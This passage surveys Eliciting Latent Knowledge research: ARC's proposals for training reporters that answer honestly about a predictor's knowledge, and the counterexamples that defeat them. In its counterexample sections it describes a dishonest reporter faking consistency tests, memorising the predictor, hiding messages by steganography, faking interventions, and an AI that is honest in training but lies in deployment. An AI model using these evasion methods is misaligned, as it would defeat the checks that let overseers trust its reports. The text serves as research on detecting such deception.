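We can also judge a reporter by how it arrives at its answers. The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers to easy questions but compute them differently, so one may score lower on some measure, such as complexity or running time. This suggests defining the truthful reporter as the one with the lowest score among those that answer the easy questions correctly.

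Christiano and colleagues try this with several costs, each of which becomes a regularizer. Training then minimizes

loss on the questions + λ × cost

where λ is a number that determines how much the cost matters. If the labels contain no mistakes, both reporters have the same loss on the questions, and training should favour whichever has the lower cost. The definition fails if there is a coherent case in which the simulator is cheaper.

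### Description length

The most familiar approach is to penalize the amount of information needed to describe the reporter. The human simulator has to contain the person's whole world model, a method of inference, and a way to extract the footage from the predictor. The direct translator only has to define each human concept in the predictor's terms, without all the relationships between concepts, so its description seems shorter.

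For a neural network, the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters, θ₁² + θ₂² + …, is a rough stand-in for description length. Developers could increase the translator's advantage by training a reporter to answer only one kind of question, such as where the diamonds are. The translator would then need only a few concepts, while the simulator would still need the person's whole model. A trustworthy narrow reporter could still be useful, because developers could train a general reporter to agree with it.

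The counterexample is a predictor with a very large Bayes net. The simulator's length depends only on the person's model, so it stays the same as the predictor grows, but the translator's length may keep rising. Suppose someone asks how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents solid bodies, the translation may be fairly short. It gets longer if the predictor represents molecules, and longer again for atoms and for fields. Christiano and colleagues concede that the translator can't keep growing forever, because the physical world has finite complexity, but the counterexample only requires it to become longer than the simulator.

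### The crossover in the Game of Life

In the Game of Life example, the translator has to store the pattern of cells for each object people recognize, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells in the patterns. The simulator stores people's rules for how objects behave, such as that one kind of object has 13 cells and moves straight ahead at speed 2, and that an active region emits one on 0.1% of steps. Rules like these hardly get longer when the objects get bigger. Christiano and colleagues assume that the rules grow more slowly than the patterns, so the translator becomes the more complex reporter once the objects are large enough.

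The simulator becomes the simpler option when the patterns take more bits to store than the rules. In an invented example with five objects of n cells each, the patterns take 5n bits and the rules take 40,000 + 100√n bits.

| Cells in each object | Direct translator (bits) | Human simulator (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5,000 | about 43,000 |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 100,000 | 500,000 | about 72,000 |

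Here the simulator takes fewer bits for any object with more than 10,000 cells. The calculation assumes that the patterns have no shorter description. A large pattern made of many copies of a small one would take far fewer bits, but not every object is guaranteed to have such a pattern.

*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* (2021), an earlier analysis from a week's work with Christiano, suggests that the simulator may be simpler than the translator even for small objects. A system has to learn how the grid works to forecast it, and has to learn the people's model to answer questions that use their concepts. Once the system has learned both, the simulator needs only a short routine to combine them, while the translator also needs a map between them. This analysis includes the people's model in the length of both reporters, whereas the later report includes it only in the simulator's.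 The difference matters because the translator is shorter only if it can define an object without also storing how people expect the object to behave.

The earlier analysis also describes a dangerous mistake the simulator could make. People want to protect a glider, a small moving pattern, so they surround it with thick walls of stable cells. Part of a wall then turns into a churning region that regulates itself to keep its cell counts constant. People see only the counts, so the simulator reports that the wall is intact while an adversary gets through it and changes the glider's path.

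### Penalizing changes to the reporter

Several entries to the Alignment Research Center's prize contest proposed penalizing changes in the reporter instead of its total length. Developers would train a series of gradually more complex predictors, each with its own reporter, and penalize the difference between each reporter and the one before. For a very simple predictor, the direct translator may be the simplest reporter. Switching to a human simulator later would always take some minimum number of bits, so if each new predictor differs only slightly from the last, updating the translator should take fewer bits than switching. Many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest.

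The counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second way of predicting. In the Game of Life, a predictor that reasons about cells might start to reason about gliders as well and average the two forecasts. It might give the glider forecast very little weight at first, so the predictor itself would change gradually. But the translator needs a complete new translation as soon as the glider model appears, and adding a human simulator for that model may be simpler. The resulting reporter would be honest about some of the predictor's knowledge and simulate a person for the rest.

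A predictor that uses both cells and gliders might have a way to convert one into the other, which the reporter could reuse. The Alignment Research Center replies that the predictor may perform better if the bits needed for that conversion are used to improve its new model until that model replaces the old one.

### Computation time

Developers could instead penalize the time a reporter takes to answer. The simulator has to do inference in the person's whole model even for a single question, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. In practice, developers would calculate the time from the network's design and its input, because gradient descent needs a penalty that changes smoothly with the parameters.

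A very large predictor is also a problem because it can make the translator slow. If the predictor's Bayes net has 10¹³ nodes, the translator may have to look at a great many of them to answer almost any question, which is slow even if each node takes little work. The same problem arises in the Game of Life. To check whether an object is present, the translator has to compare every cell in the object's pattern. The simulator only has to check whether the people's observations fit their model. Christiano and colleagues assume that people observe larger objects more coarsely, so the simulator's work grows more slowly with the object's size than the translator's does.

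However, the translator has an advantage that may grow with the predictor. Inference can be extremely hard, and the translator can use what the predictor has already inferred, while the simulator has to do its own inference in the person's model. The better that inference has to be, the longer it takes. Exact inference is almost certainly not quick in general. For example, someone who sees an encrypted message would have to break the code to infer what it says. If exact inference in the person's model were quick, the simulator's time would stay constant as the predictor grew, and the simulator would eventually be faster than the translator.

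Hard problems favour the translator only if they affect the training loss. The predictor might also be unable to decrypt an encrypted message, in which case neither reporter could answer questions about its contents. To favour the translator, the training set would need problems that the predictor has solved but that would take the simulator a long time, and the simulator would have to have no easier way to save time. Christiano and colleagues don't know how to build such a training set, but they can't rule it out, and they find this counterexample much less discouraging than the others.

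### Dependence on downstream variables

The predictor computes the future footage last, since no further computation is needed once it has a forecast. The simulator needs this footage, while the translator can use variables computed earlier, such as those representing the diamond itself. A reporter that depends on the final footage may therefore be the simulator.

To turn this into a cost, developers can add together two amounts of computation:

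cost = work the predictor does to produce the variables the reporter reads + work the reporter does itself

The second term is necessary because a reporter could otherwise read only the predictor's inputs and repeat all the later steps without penalty. Christiano and colleagues suggest a way to measure both terms at once. The predictor samples a possible state of the world by applying a series of calculations to random noise. Developers give the reporter only the noise and the original inputs, so it must recompute any later variable it uses, and they penalize the total time.

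Suppose the predictor works through an hour of events in order. A thief takes the diamond at minute 10 and puts up a fake screen, which tears at minute 50. The translator can report the theft after following the first ten minutes. The simulator has to continue to minute 50, because what people will believe depends on whether they will see the tear. In this case, the translator needs less computation, so selecting for speed favours it.

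A more careful thief reverses the order. This thief rigs the camera after five minutes so that it will always show the diamond in place, then takes the diamond after twenty minutes, but only if nobody can detect it. By the fifth minute it is certain that people will think the diamond is safe, but not whether the thief will take it. The translator has to keep calculating until the twentieth minute, while a reporter that needs to know only what people will believe can stop at the fifth.

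Training could produce a reporter that uses this shortcut. When each step of the predictor's calculation takes a lot of computation, a reporter can save time by pausing after each step to look for an argument that settles the answer. An honest reporter looks for an argument that the diamond is safe. A slightly faster one stops when it finds an argument either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is. Both reporters match the labels on the training set, and the second uses less computation if its extra stopping condition ever lets it finish sooner. The faster reporter would then answer "safe" as soon as the careful thief had rigged the camera. The vault's planner might choose to rig the camera itself, because that would get the reporter to approve its plan.

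This reporter often works out what really happened, so it is not a pure human simulator. Christiano and colleagues find this somewhat encouraging. If the penalties could force every successful reporter to include a direct translator, an AI-assisted person might be able to use imitative generalization to find both the translator and the shortcuts that help the reporter score well. The person could then answer questions using only the translator. Christiano and colleagues give less than even odds that they can improve the penalties enough for this to work.

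### Using fewer of the predictor's variables

Contest entrants suggested other ways to limit what the reporter reads, and the Alignment Research Center found a counterexample to each:

- **Penalize the number of variables read.** If the reporter can choose which variables to read, it may need fewer of them to determine what people will believe than what is true, as in the case of the careful thief.
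- **Give the reporter a small fixed set of variables for each question.** A predictor might store its knowledge as a list of claims, with each claim's position depending on the order in which it noticed things. No fixed set would then contain the answer reliably.
- **Give the reporter a random selection.** Some selections might be enough for the translator but not for the simulator. If the simulator needs far fewer variables, though, almost every selection that allows honest answers may allow simulation too.

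A more ambitious proposal was to compress the predictor's state until it could answer a chosen set of questions but no longer reveal what people would see. The most efficient compression might use a human simulator to work out what a person would believe about the chosen questions, then keep only that. The simplest version would have to list every possible world, which is far too slow, so this counterexample works only if there is a shortcut. The Alignment Research Center expects that the best practical compression would translate honestly in some places and imitate people in others.

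### Compatibility with many predictors

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. To find out whether there is a diamond in the room, it might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal, and that check is meaningless in a predictor where those nodes represent something else. The simulator uses only the nodes for the footage, so it still gives sensible answers if everything else in the predictor changes. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalizing a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works well with. A reporter works well with a predictor if people find its answers plausible given the predictor's forecasts.

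Nobody can count all these predictors, so the loss term measures how easy it is to find one:

cost = L(actual predictor) − L(best alternative predictor) + complexity of the reporter

L is the complexity of a predictor plus a penalty for answers that people find implausible when the reporter is attached to the predictor. The search for an alternative predictor minimizes L.

With invented numbers, suppose the actual predictor has an L of 1,000. The translator works only with predictors that share most of its structure, so the best alternative has an L of 950. The simulator works with much simpler predictors, and its best alternative has an L of 300. If the translator's own complexity is 200 and the simulator's is 100, the costs are:

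- Direct translator: 1,000 − 950 + 200 = 250
- Human simulator: 1,000 − 300 + 100 = 800

The translator is the more complex reporter, but its parameters do two jobs, because they also describe a large part of the predictor.

A simulator can defeat this penalty by memorizing the actual predictor. Before each answer, it checks one randomly chosen part of the predictor and gives a nonsensical answer if that part is not as expected. The simulator then works with only one predictor, and the check takes hardly any time. It must store a description of the predictor, but that may be short. For example, the rules of the Game of Life, which determine whether each cell in a grid is alive or dead at the next step, fit in a sentence but can govern a grid of any size. A predictor can therefore be simple enough to memorize and still large enough to make direct translation long and slow.

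A realistic predictor also needs a lot of information about how the world starts out, including what people are like. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this saves the proposal, because the simulator accounts for the predictor's knowledge of people just as well as the translator does. They consider the question open and still find the penalty promising in what seems to be the usual case, where the reporter is much simpler than the predictor.

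Two contest entries tried to close the loophole by also penalizing reporters that someone could easily alter to work with many predictors. The Alignment Research Center replies that the simulator could be an obfuscated program, one that runs normally but is too scrambled for anyone to adapt. Altering it would be as hard as training a new simulator, so it would escape the penalty.

### Christiano's two-headed scheme

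The idea that the translator can offset its own length by describing part of the predictor comes from a scheme Christiano proposed earlier in 2021. The scheme was meant for simulators that reuse the predictor's own knowledge of people. Suppose the world model takes N bits to describe, where N is a trillion. Christiano's figures for the head are 10,000 bits if it translates and 1,000 if it simulates, so a preference for short descriptions selects the simulator, at N + 1,000 bits, over the translator, at N + 10,000.

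Christiano's objection to this accounting is that the translator pays for language twice. The world model already includes people who use language, and the translation head specifies it again. To avoid the double charge, Christiano would train one model with both heads and count its bits in two stages:

1. Choose both heads and half of the world model, leaving out how people answer questions. This takes N/2 + 1,000 + 10,000 bits.
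2. Choose the other half, but consider only versions in which the two heads agree on the training set. This takes N/2 − 10,000 bits.

The saving in the second stage comes from having fewer options. Picking one item from 1,024 takes 10 bits, but only 2 if just four of the items are allowed. Most ways of completing the world model contain people who do not use language the way the translation head does. If only one completion in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ makes the heads agree, the choice takes 10,000 fewer bits. The total is then N + 1,000, the same as for the simulator alone.

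The figure of 10,000 depends on the assumption that a randomly chosen model of people is as likely to use language correctly as a randomly chosen translation head. Even if this is right, the scheme only removes the simulator's advantage. Christiano doubted that agreement could ever save more than the complexity of the translation head, since a model can always make the heads agree by copying one into the other.

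To break the tie, Christiano would add examples in which a more careful labelling process had corrected the ordinary labellers. The 1,000-bit simulator of the ordinary labellers does not fit these examples. A simulator of the careful process does, but it might take 2,000 bits. If the two heads still have to agree only on the original, simpler examples, an honest head paired with an ordinary simulator again takes N + 1,000 bits. Pairs that use the careful simulator to give the answers take at least N + 2,000 bits. Christiano called the assumptions behind this calculation somewhat heroic.

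### Hubinger's objections

Evan Hubinger, who worked on these ideas with Christiano, found several ways to break the scheme in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021). One concerns how the model divides its parameters between the two stages. The calculation assumes that putting the model of people in the second stage adds nothing to the penalty. But if the penalty is the sum of squared parameters, spreading the computation evenly reduces it, which may favour a different division. Hubinger thinks developers could fix this with networks that can grow and a penalty proportional to their size.

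A harder problem is that a bad model can use the second stage to save bits on something else. It might replace the agreement condition with a condition that its world model be logically consistent, for example, and so avoid paying for every detail that consistency already determines. An honest model can impose both conditions, but their savings may overlap. Suppose consistency alone saves 6,000 bits, agreement alone saves 10,000, and the two together save only 13,000. The totals are then:

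- Simulator with the consistency condition: N + 1,000 − 6,000 = N − 5,000
- Both heads with both conditions: N + 11,000 − 13,000 = N − 2,000

These figures are invented, but any overlap would give the simulator the advantage.

Hubinger considers a related attack close to fatal. The agreement condition applies to the training set, so a bad model can instead require that its world model predict one part of each training input from another. This requirement could determine most of the world model, including language, so the agreement condition would save almost no complexity.

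Requiring agreement on all possible inputs would keep the condition from revealing anything about the training set. But people can't answer every possible question, so the condition has to exclude questions they would not understand. This exception creates a loophole, which Hubinger calls "rocks for brains". If the people modeled in the second stage understand nothing, every question is excluded and the condition is satisfied automatically. The condition then rules out no models of this kind, and the translator does not recover its 10,000 bits. A model of people can also save bits by leaving out complicated events. For example, it might contain only people who never choose to live for a million years, so the heads need not agree about what someone who had lived that long would say.

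Hubinger's proposed fixes are partial. One variant of the scheme doubles the penalty for avoiding complicated events, which may not be enough. For the "rocks for brains" problem, Hubinger suggests requiring agreement only on basic facts about the world, if someone can define "basic" without using a model of people. This seems manageable to Hubinger, but the definition would have to cover enough questions to determine how language works.

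### Bounds on the cost of translation

All these counterexamples rely on direct translation being complex or slow, so a limit on its complexity and running time might help. Christiano hoped to base this limit on the part of the predictor that uses a fact, but that leaves out any calculation the predictor never did, such as comparing the diamond's position with that of the vault's walls.

A later argument sets an upper limit for each question separately. It uses Demski's measure, which scores a method by its program length plus the logarithm of its running time. Someone splits the question into simpler ones, and splits those again, until the predictor's state contains the answer to each. They then write a program for every step that combines the answers. If the programs have a total length of 160 bits and take 4,096 steps to run, their score is 160 + log₂ 4,096 = 172. The lowest-scoring method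 for answering the question therefore scores at most 172, and may score much lower.

The same argument works for any finite list of questions, which could be enough for a vault owner who mainly wants to know whether the diamond is there. It does not limit the resources a reporter would need to answer every possible question, because there is always a harder one to ask.

The limit also does not make the translator the least demanding reporter. Developers might try to make it so by complicating the labellers' reasoning until any simulator of it would exceed the limit. But a simulator might find a shorter way to reach the same answers, so nobody would know how complicated the reasoning had to be. A third kind of reporter could also fall below the limit, answering correctly after simple actions and wrongly after complicated ones, without matching either the truth or human opinion.

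An argument from the researcher Leo Gao applies whether or not the penalty has a limit. Suppose two predictors forecast the same footage of a diamond, but only the first knows that a thief has put a screen in front of the camera. A reporter that says the diamond is there is honest about what the second predictor knows but conceals what the first knows. If people can label only simple cases, and the reporter fits those labels with either predictor, a penalty that depends only on the reporter is the same for both. A method that selects this reporter for the second predictor may therefore also select it for the first.

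The argument needs only one pair of predictors that store their shared knowledge in the same way. It therefore holds even though a reporter built for one predictor would probably produce gibberish with most others, because it would misread their internal states. The argument is a problem for penalties on description length and computation time, which depend only on the reporter. The penalties on downstream variables and on compatibility with many predictors also depend on the predictor, so they fail for other reasons, such as the careful thief and the memorized predictor.

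If they had to deploy a powerful AI at short notice, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different combinations of these penalties and reject a plan if any reporter warned of tampering. A reporter that does well in training but fails later is most likely to fail by simulating a person, so a warning that no person would have given should be believed even if only one reporter gives it. This reasoning does not hold if developers train the reporters to disagree or to raise alarms, and the method still works only if at least one reporter detects the tampering.

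## Selecting a reporter by consistency, intervention and explanation

The penalties depend on how a reporter computes each answer. Developers could also check whether a reporter's answers are consistent across many situations. The human simulator finds the most convincing story for each video separately, so its stories may be inconsistent. Suppose two plans involve nearly the same actions and footage, but tampering is obvious in only one of them. A reporter that describes tampering only in the obvious case may be a simulator.

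### The correlation test

In a more precise example from Christiano and colleagues, a robber will take the diamond unless the SmartVault prevents it. The diamond will look safe on camera whether the vault stops the robber or tampers with the sensors to hide the theft.

Some plans have a harmless-looking property, X, such as repeatedly accessing one location in the computer's memory. The repeated access can corrupt nearby memory and eventually the camera. The predictor models this mechanism, so given X it assigns a probability of 49% to tampering and 1% to a successful defence. A person can notice X but doesn't know what it does, and assigns 1% to each.

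Suppose the predictor and the person both treat the two events as independent. The direct translator reports the predictor's probabilities, so the probability it reports for both happening is 49% × 1% = 0.49%. The diamond looks safe if at least one happens, which has a probability of 49% + 1% − 0.49% = 49.51%.

The human simulator uses the predictor's forecast of the footage, so it also expects the diamond to look safe 49.51% of the time. But it explains the footage with the person's model:

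1. In the person's model, the probability of both events is 1% × 1% = 0.01%. The diamond therefore looks safe with a probability of 1% + 1% − 0.01% = 1.99%.
2. Once the diamond looks safe, the person's probability of tampering is 1/1.99, or about 50.3%. The probability of a successful defence is the same, and that of both is 0.01/1.99, or about 0.5%.
3. Multiplying these by 49.51% gives the simulator's overall probabilities, which are about 24.9% for tampering, 24.9% for a defence and 0.25% for both.

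| Given X | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering only | 48.51% | 24.63% |
| Successful defence only | 0.51% | 24.63% |
| Both | 0.49% | 0.25% |
| Neither | 50.49% | 50.49% |

Christiano and colleagues give the simulator's figure for "both" as 0.5%, but that is the probability given that the diamond looks safe. The overall figure is half as large, which makes the pattern slightly stronger. If the simulator's two events were independent, they would occur together 24.9% × 24.9% = 6.2% of the time, about 25 times as often as they do. They rarely occur together because either one alone explains the footage, so a person who accepts one has no reason to suspect the other.

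A short formula gives the direction of the effect. If L means "the diamond looks safe" and the person treats the two events as independent, the simulator's answers satisfy

P(both) ÷ [P(tampering) × P(defence)] = P_person(L | X) ÷ P_predictor(L | X)

Here the ratio is 1.99 ÷ 49.51, or about 0.04. A ratio below 1 means the events occur together less often than they would by chance. If the person instead overestimated how often the diamond would look safe, the ratio would be above 1 and the simulator would show a positive correlation.

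Developers therefore have to find out which way the person is wrong before they know which correlation to penalize. They can run the reporter on many inputs and record whether X holds, whether there was tampering, whether the diamond is safe, and whether it looks safe. The frequencies of the sixteen possible combinations are enough to run the test.

The two events may not be independent. For example, the vault might have enough resources to defend the diamond or tamper with the camera, but not both. The direct translator would then also report a negative correlation, though Christiano and colleagues expect the simulator's to be stronger.

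### Faking the pattern

A reporter that has to pass such tests can't treat each video separately. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory about provers who try to convince a checker that has little computing power. A single prover can work out the most convincing thing to say, but two provers who cannot communicate have a much harder task, because their answers must be consistent even though neither knows what the other will be asked. Similarly, if developers choose the inputs at random, a dishonest reporter may have to consider a huge number of other situations before it answers, so honesty might be the way to pass that takes the least computation.

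However, a bad reporter could fake the pattern as follows:

1. It starts with the probabilities that the human simulator would give.
2. It looks for a property X of the current input, and two other facts, Y and Z, that simulation would make suspiciously correlated given X.
3. It adjusts its probabilities for Y and Z to push the correlation the other way, without changing what it expects the camera to show.
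4. It repeats this for enough combinations to pass.

In the vault example, the reporter would move some probability from "tampering only" and "successful defence only" to "both". It would leave "neither" unchanged, because that is the probability that the diamond will not look safe. It might even look more consistent than the direct translator, because it can make the correlations stronger than they would be in honest answers.

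Most of this work depends only on the person's model, so it still takes little compute as the predictor grows. But finding out whether the person over- or underestimates the chance that the diamond will look safe seems to require running the predictor many times. A medium-sized model may be enough for this. If the person's model has size N and the predictor has size 10¹² × N, a model of size 2N might reveal many of the person's mistakes with a tiny fraction of the compute.

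Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating consistency checks always exists. If none did, consistency alone would determine the truth, but in practice people also need a preference for simple theories to choose between consistent stories. They consider this argument far from conclusive, and think some consistency check might still make honesty much easier than cheating.

Consistency could also make the translator shorter. Suppose the predictor represents the world in terms of quarks. The reporter could specify only a family of possible definitions of "diamond", rather than spell out which arrangements of quarks are diamonds, and training could search this family for a definition that fits what people know. People know that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly, and a few such facts may be enough to single them out. The other facts would then confirm that the search had found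 the right definition. However, the family must exclude the human simulator, which also fits everything people know, and it is unclear whether a suitable family exists.

### Changing the scene

Before the 2021 report, Christiano considered defining the correspondence map c by how it behaves when something in the scene changes. Let t be a change that people can describe in ordinary language, such as turning the camera slightly to the left. A function f applies the change to a history in the person's model, and f′ applies it to a history in the predictor's. The map should then satisfy

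c(f′(t, s′)) = f(t, c(s′))

The change comes before the translation on the left and after it on the right. The condition requires both orders to give the same history, a property mathematicians call commuting.

Suppose a hacked camera is playing a recording of a cat, and turning the camera doesn't affect the recording. The intended map meets the condition because translating before or after the camera turns gives the same result, a hacked camera that points further left. The simulator's indirect map fails the condition. If it translates the original history first, it gives a real cat, which should move across the picture when the camera turns in the person's model. If the camera turns first, the footage stays the same, and the indirect map still gives a cat in the middle of the picture.

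This test only works if f′ really turns the camera in the predictor's model. Nobody can read the predictor's histories well enough to label examples of this, so f′ would have to be learned along with c. Training could then find a version of f′ that relies on the indirect map. This f′ would translate the history into the person's model, apply the change there, and output any predictor history that gives the matching video. To turn the hacked camera, it might output a history in which the hacker's recording also pans left, and the indirect map would pass the test. Christiano could not find a way to learn changes in the predictor's model that avoided this problem.

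Sam Marks won a prize in the ELK contest for a proposal to penalize the human simulator by requiring that small changes in the world produce only small changes in the reporter's answers. For example, a thief might repeatedly put up a screen showing the undisturbed room, taking one second on the first attempt and half as long on each later one. The tenth attempt takes about two milliseconds, fast enough to fall between two camera frames. The direct translator describes the ninth and tenth attempts in much the same way, but the human simulator abruptly switches from reporting a missing diamond on the first nine attempts to reporting a safe one on the tenth.

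Developers still need a measure of closeness, and the obvious one, comparing the predictor's internal states, may be unreliable. The Alignment Research Center argues that a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, where adding the word "not" hardly changes the state but reverses the meaning, and so reverses the honest answer. Requiring the predictor to represent the world more smoothly may not help, because small changes in the world can have large effects. For example, a slight change in a ball's momentum can completely change where it is a few seconds later.

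### Varied answers and useful answers

The contest's judges gave a main prize to each proposal that overcame every counterexample the center had already published. They also gave 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, some for ideas that failed for a known reason.

One of these ideas was to reward varied answers. The direct translator can tell a safe diamond from a stolen one even when the footage is identical, while the human simulator cannot. Developers might therefore favour reporters whose answers are hard to predict or depend strongly on the predictor's internal state.

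A simulator can defeat this by using the predictor's state as a random seed, a string of numbers that determines an arbitrary choice. It works out which worlds a person would consider possible given the footage and uses the seed to pick one. If a person would think tampering 25% likely, the simulator reports tampering in about a quarter of such cases, whether or not it happened. Its answers vary with the predictor's state but carry no information about the diamond. The extra step is simple, so the simulator can still be much simpler and faster than the direct translator.

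The most popular idea among the prizewinners was to require that the reporter's answers be useful to a second AI, which might have to guess the predictor's internal state or forecast what the sensors will show. Developers would reward the reporter according to how well the second AI did with its answers. The second AI would struggle to use arbitrary answers, especially if it had little computing power.

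The counterexample is steganography, or hiding a message inside innocent-looking text. The reporter could encode information for the second AI in its choice of words. It could also choose its answers to questions that people can't check so that those answers spell out the message. The answers to 100 yes-or-no questions of this kind can carry 100 bits.

Entrants proposed limiting the reporter to short standard answers and requiring the answers to be consistent. A reporter could still hide a message in unconstrained details of a consistent story, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. Developers could avoid questions about the Moon, but whenever tampering is possible, many details of the vault are also unconstrained. The reporter could even use its answer about whether tampering occurred to encode the message. Encoding a message in a consistent story may be hard, so the Alignment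 Research Center considered the assumption that a reporter could do it more pessimistic than its earlier assumptions, and therefore awarded these entries prizes.

Other entries used consistency less directly, or tried to get better training data:

| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Make the predictor hand part of its work to a model of human reasoning, so that it benefits from describing the situation honestly | The predictor can describe an imaginary room with a computer running whatever calculation it needs. |
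| Reward answers that help a person forecast the footage | The simulator's answers help more, because they assume that the world works as the person expects. |
| Train several reporters and favour those that agree | This only helps if some of them already translate honestly, and simulators may agree with each other more. |
| Hide random parts of the input | A simulator can give the best answer a person would accept, allowing for what it can't see. |
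| Train in simulations where developers know the truth | Realistic simulations are very hard to build, and honesty in them may not carry over to the real world. |
| Learn from increasingly careful evaluators and extrapolate | The reporter may imitate an evaluator who is better than any in training but still misses some tampering. |

Most of these counterexamples assume that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating. They show that the proposals are not reliable definitions, but a proposal could still work in practice where that assumption is false.

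### Interventions defined by the reporter

Demski won a prize for a proposal that uses the reporter to change the predictor. It is easiest to follow if the predictor reasons with a Bayes net:

1. A person questions the reporter about a situation, then chooses a hypothetical change, such as "What if the diamond had been stolen at minute 10?"
2. A search finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give the corresponding answer.
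3. The predictor recalculates everything that depends on the changed variables.
4. The reporter answers further questions about the new state, and the person judges whether the answers are plausible.

With a direct translator, the search should change the variables that represent the diamond. The later steps would follow from that change, so the pedestal would also be empty at minute 20. With a human simulator, which bases its answers on the footage, the smallest change might be to remove the diamond only from the footage around minute 10. The predictor computes the footage last and no other variable depends on it, so the diamond might be back on its pedestal at minute 20 without anyone having returned it.

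The person also has an advantage over the simulator. They know that the diamond is gone, however complicated the situation is, because its removal was the hypothetical change. If the changed state still produces normal footage, a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer will say the diamond is safe, and the person will know this is wrong. By contrast, when an operator plans the tampering and labels the result, the labels cover only plans that people can understand.

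The Alignment Research Center has two objections. First, the reporter may depend on many scattered parts of the predictor, so there may be no small, clean change that corresponds to a different answer. Second, the reporter could fake the interventions. Suppose it always checks one part of the predictor's state, which the center calls the signal. If the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a person. If someone has altered the signal, the reporter reads the alteration as a coded description of the hypothetical change, then simulates a person who has seen the footage and knows about that change.

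Altering the signal is far easier than realistically changing the diamond's history, so the search will alter the signal. The reporter's later answers will then seem plausible, because a person would give the same ones under the same assumption. Demski suggests penalizing reporters that always look for messages in the same place, but a reporter could spread its messages throughout the predictor. The proposal therefore needs an independent way to tell whether an intervention is genuine.

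### Reasons for consistency

All these tests check whether a reporter's answers are consistent, and a dishonest reporter might pass every one. Christiano and colleagues propose also examining why the answers are consistent.

People believe, for example, that a diamond in a room at minute 10 will probably still be there at minute 11. The direct translator's answers follow this pattern because the predictor internally links the diamond's position at one time to its position at the next. The simulator's answers follow it because the simulator selects stories that a person would find consistent, and the footage happens to allow one. If developers could trace these reasons, they could distinguish the two reporters.

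In the 2021 report, a reason is roughly a way to verify that the answers are probably consistent. The least informative reason is just that the pattern holds when someone runs the whole model on many inputs. A better reason might be that one neuron represents the diamond's presence at minute 10, another represents its presence at minute 11, and the two are strongly connected.

Christiano and colleagues suggest three ways to use such reasons. The simplest is to prefer the reporter whose consistency has the shortest explanation. A few local facts about the predictor may be enough to explain the translator's consistency. An explanation of the simulator's consistency has to account for patterns in the footage and then for how the simulator turns them into consistent answers. Another way is to prefer explanations that rely on facts about the predictor rather than the reporter, but nobody has defined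 this distinction.

The third way treats honesty as a hypothesis, H, that the predictor and the person have models of the same reality and the reporter correctly matches the parts of those models. Developers would compare how likely they are to find a given reason to believe H if H is true with how likely they are to find it for a random reporter. Suppose only one reporter in a million is honest. The reason would have to be more than a million times as likely under H before honesty became more likely than not. If the reporter contains machinery that searches for consistent stories, its consistency would be unsurprising even if H were false, so it hardly supports H.

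This kind of evidence would be hard for a reporter to fake. If it infers what the developers want and answers to match, that reasoning becomes part of the explanation for its consistency. Christiano and colleagues were more excited about this approach than any other in the report, but they admitted it was vague because they could not say exactly what a reason is.

### The usual reason for a prediction

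Over the following year, the Alignment Research Center turned almost entirely to this approach. Christiano described it, as joint work with Mark Xu, in the center's November 2022 *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The method tests only whether the usual reason explains why the predictor predicts a visible diamond, without translating the predictor's state into human concepts.

Developers first collect situations in which the diamond looks safe because it is safe. They then look for a mechanistic explanation of why the predictor keeps forecasting a diamond on camera. The explanation can use only the predictor's weights and the kind of inputs it gets. In a predictor that simulates physics, the explanation might be that the diamond's atoms stay in a stable arrangement, so they reflect light the same way in every frame. When the predictor forecasts a diamond in a new situation, the developers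 check whether the same explanation applies.

Normally, the picture stays the same between two frames because the diamond's atoms stay where they are. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake, the picture stays the same because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. If the thief plays a recording, the camera no longer receives light from the diamond. Even an atom-for-atom replica would count as unusual. Atoms normally stay in place because the forces between them resist small disturbances, but the swap is a very large disturbance that happened to end in the same arrangement.

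Christiano suggests that we could define a thief's action as not stealing the diamond if it leaves the diamond on camera for the usual reason. This gives "the diamond is safe" a meaning without specifying c, but it covers only this one claim, and a reporter that answers arbitrary questions would need much more.

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual processing, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. A predictor might process a strange-looking video in its usual way, or an ordinary-looking one in a very unusual way. Mechanistic anomaly detection might also catch an AI that gives honest forecasts in training to avoid being replaced, then lies once it is in use. The AI relies on its knowledge of the world in both cases, but produces its outputs for different reasons.

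### Rare causes and clever defences

The usual explanation may have many parts, and the training data may contain some undetected tampering. The Alignment Research Center therefore needs a way to separate good reasons from bad ones without knowing which are which. In the simplest case, N separate reasons can make the diamond look safe, with probabilities p₁ to p_N. Developers choose a small number ε that is larger than the share they think is bad. A set S of reasons is "plausibly good" if

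sum of pₖ over the reasons in S ≥ (1 − ε) × (p₁ + … + p_N)

For a new forecast, they find the plausibly good set that explains the least of it. If that set does not explain the forecast, they treat the forecast as suspicious.

Suppose nobody attempts a theft in 90% of the training cases, a guard stops the thief in 9.5%, and tampering hides the theft in 0.5%. If ε is 1%, a plausibly good set must include the first two reasons but can leave out tampering. A forecast is therefore suspicious if it depends on tampering, but not if it depends on the guard.

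A harmless reason that occurs in only 0.3% of cases would also be suspicious. Christiano considers such false alarms manageable, because developers can choose a smaller ε or ask the AI for plans that work in more typical ways. The method must also limit which sets are allowed. If a set could exclude individual cases at will, then for almost any case, some plausibly good set would fail to explain it.

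A more serious problem arises when the AI does something useful but new. If the training data contains no attempted thefts, a clever defence against one would be just as unfamiliar as tampering. The developers would then reject a plan that protects the diamond.

Christiano's proposed remedy uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. In training, both show that all is well for the same reason, which is that the diamond is there. A clever defence keeps the diamond in place, so the diamond still affects both sensors. Tampering affects the sensors without involving the diamond.

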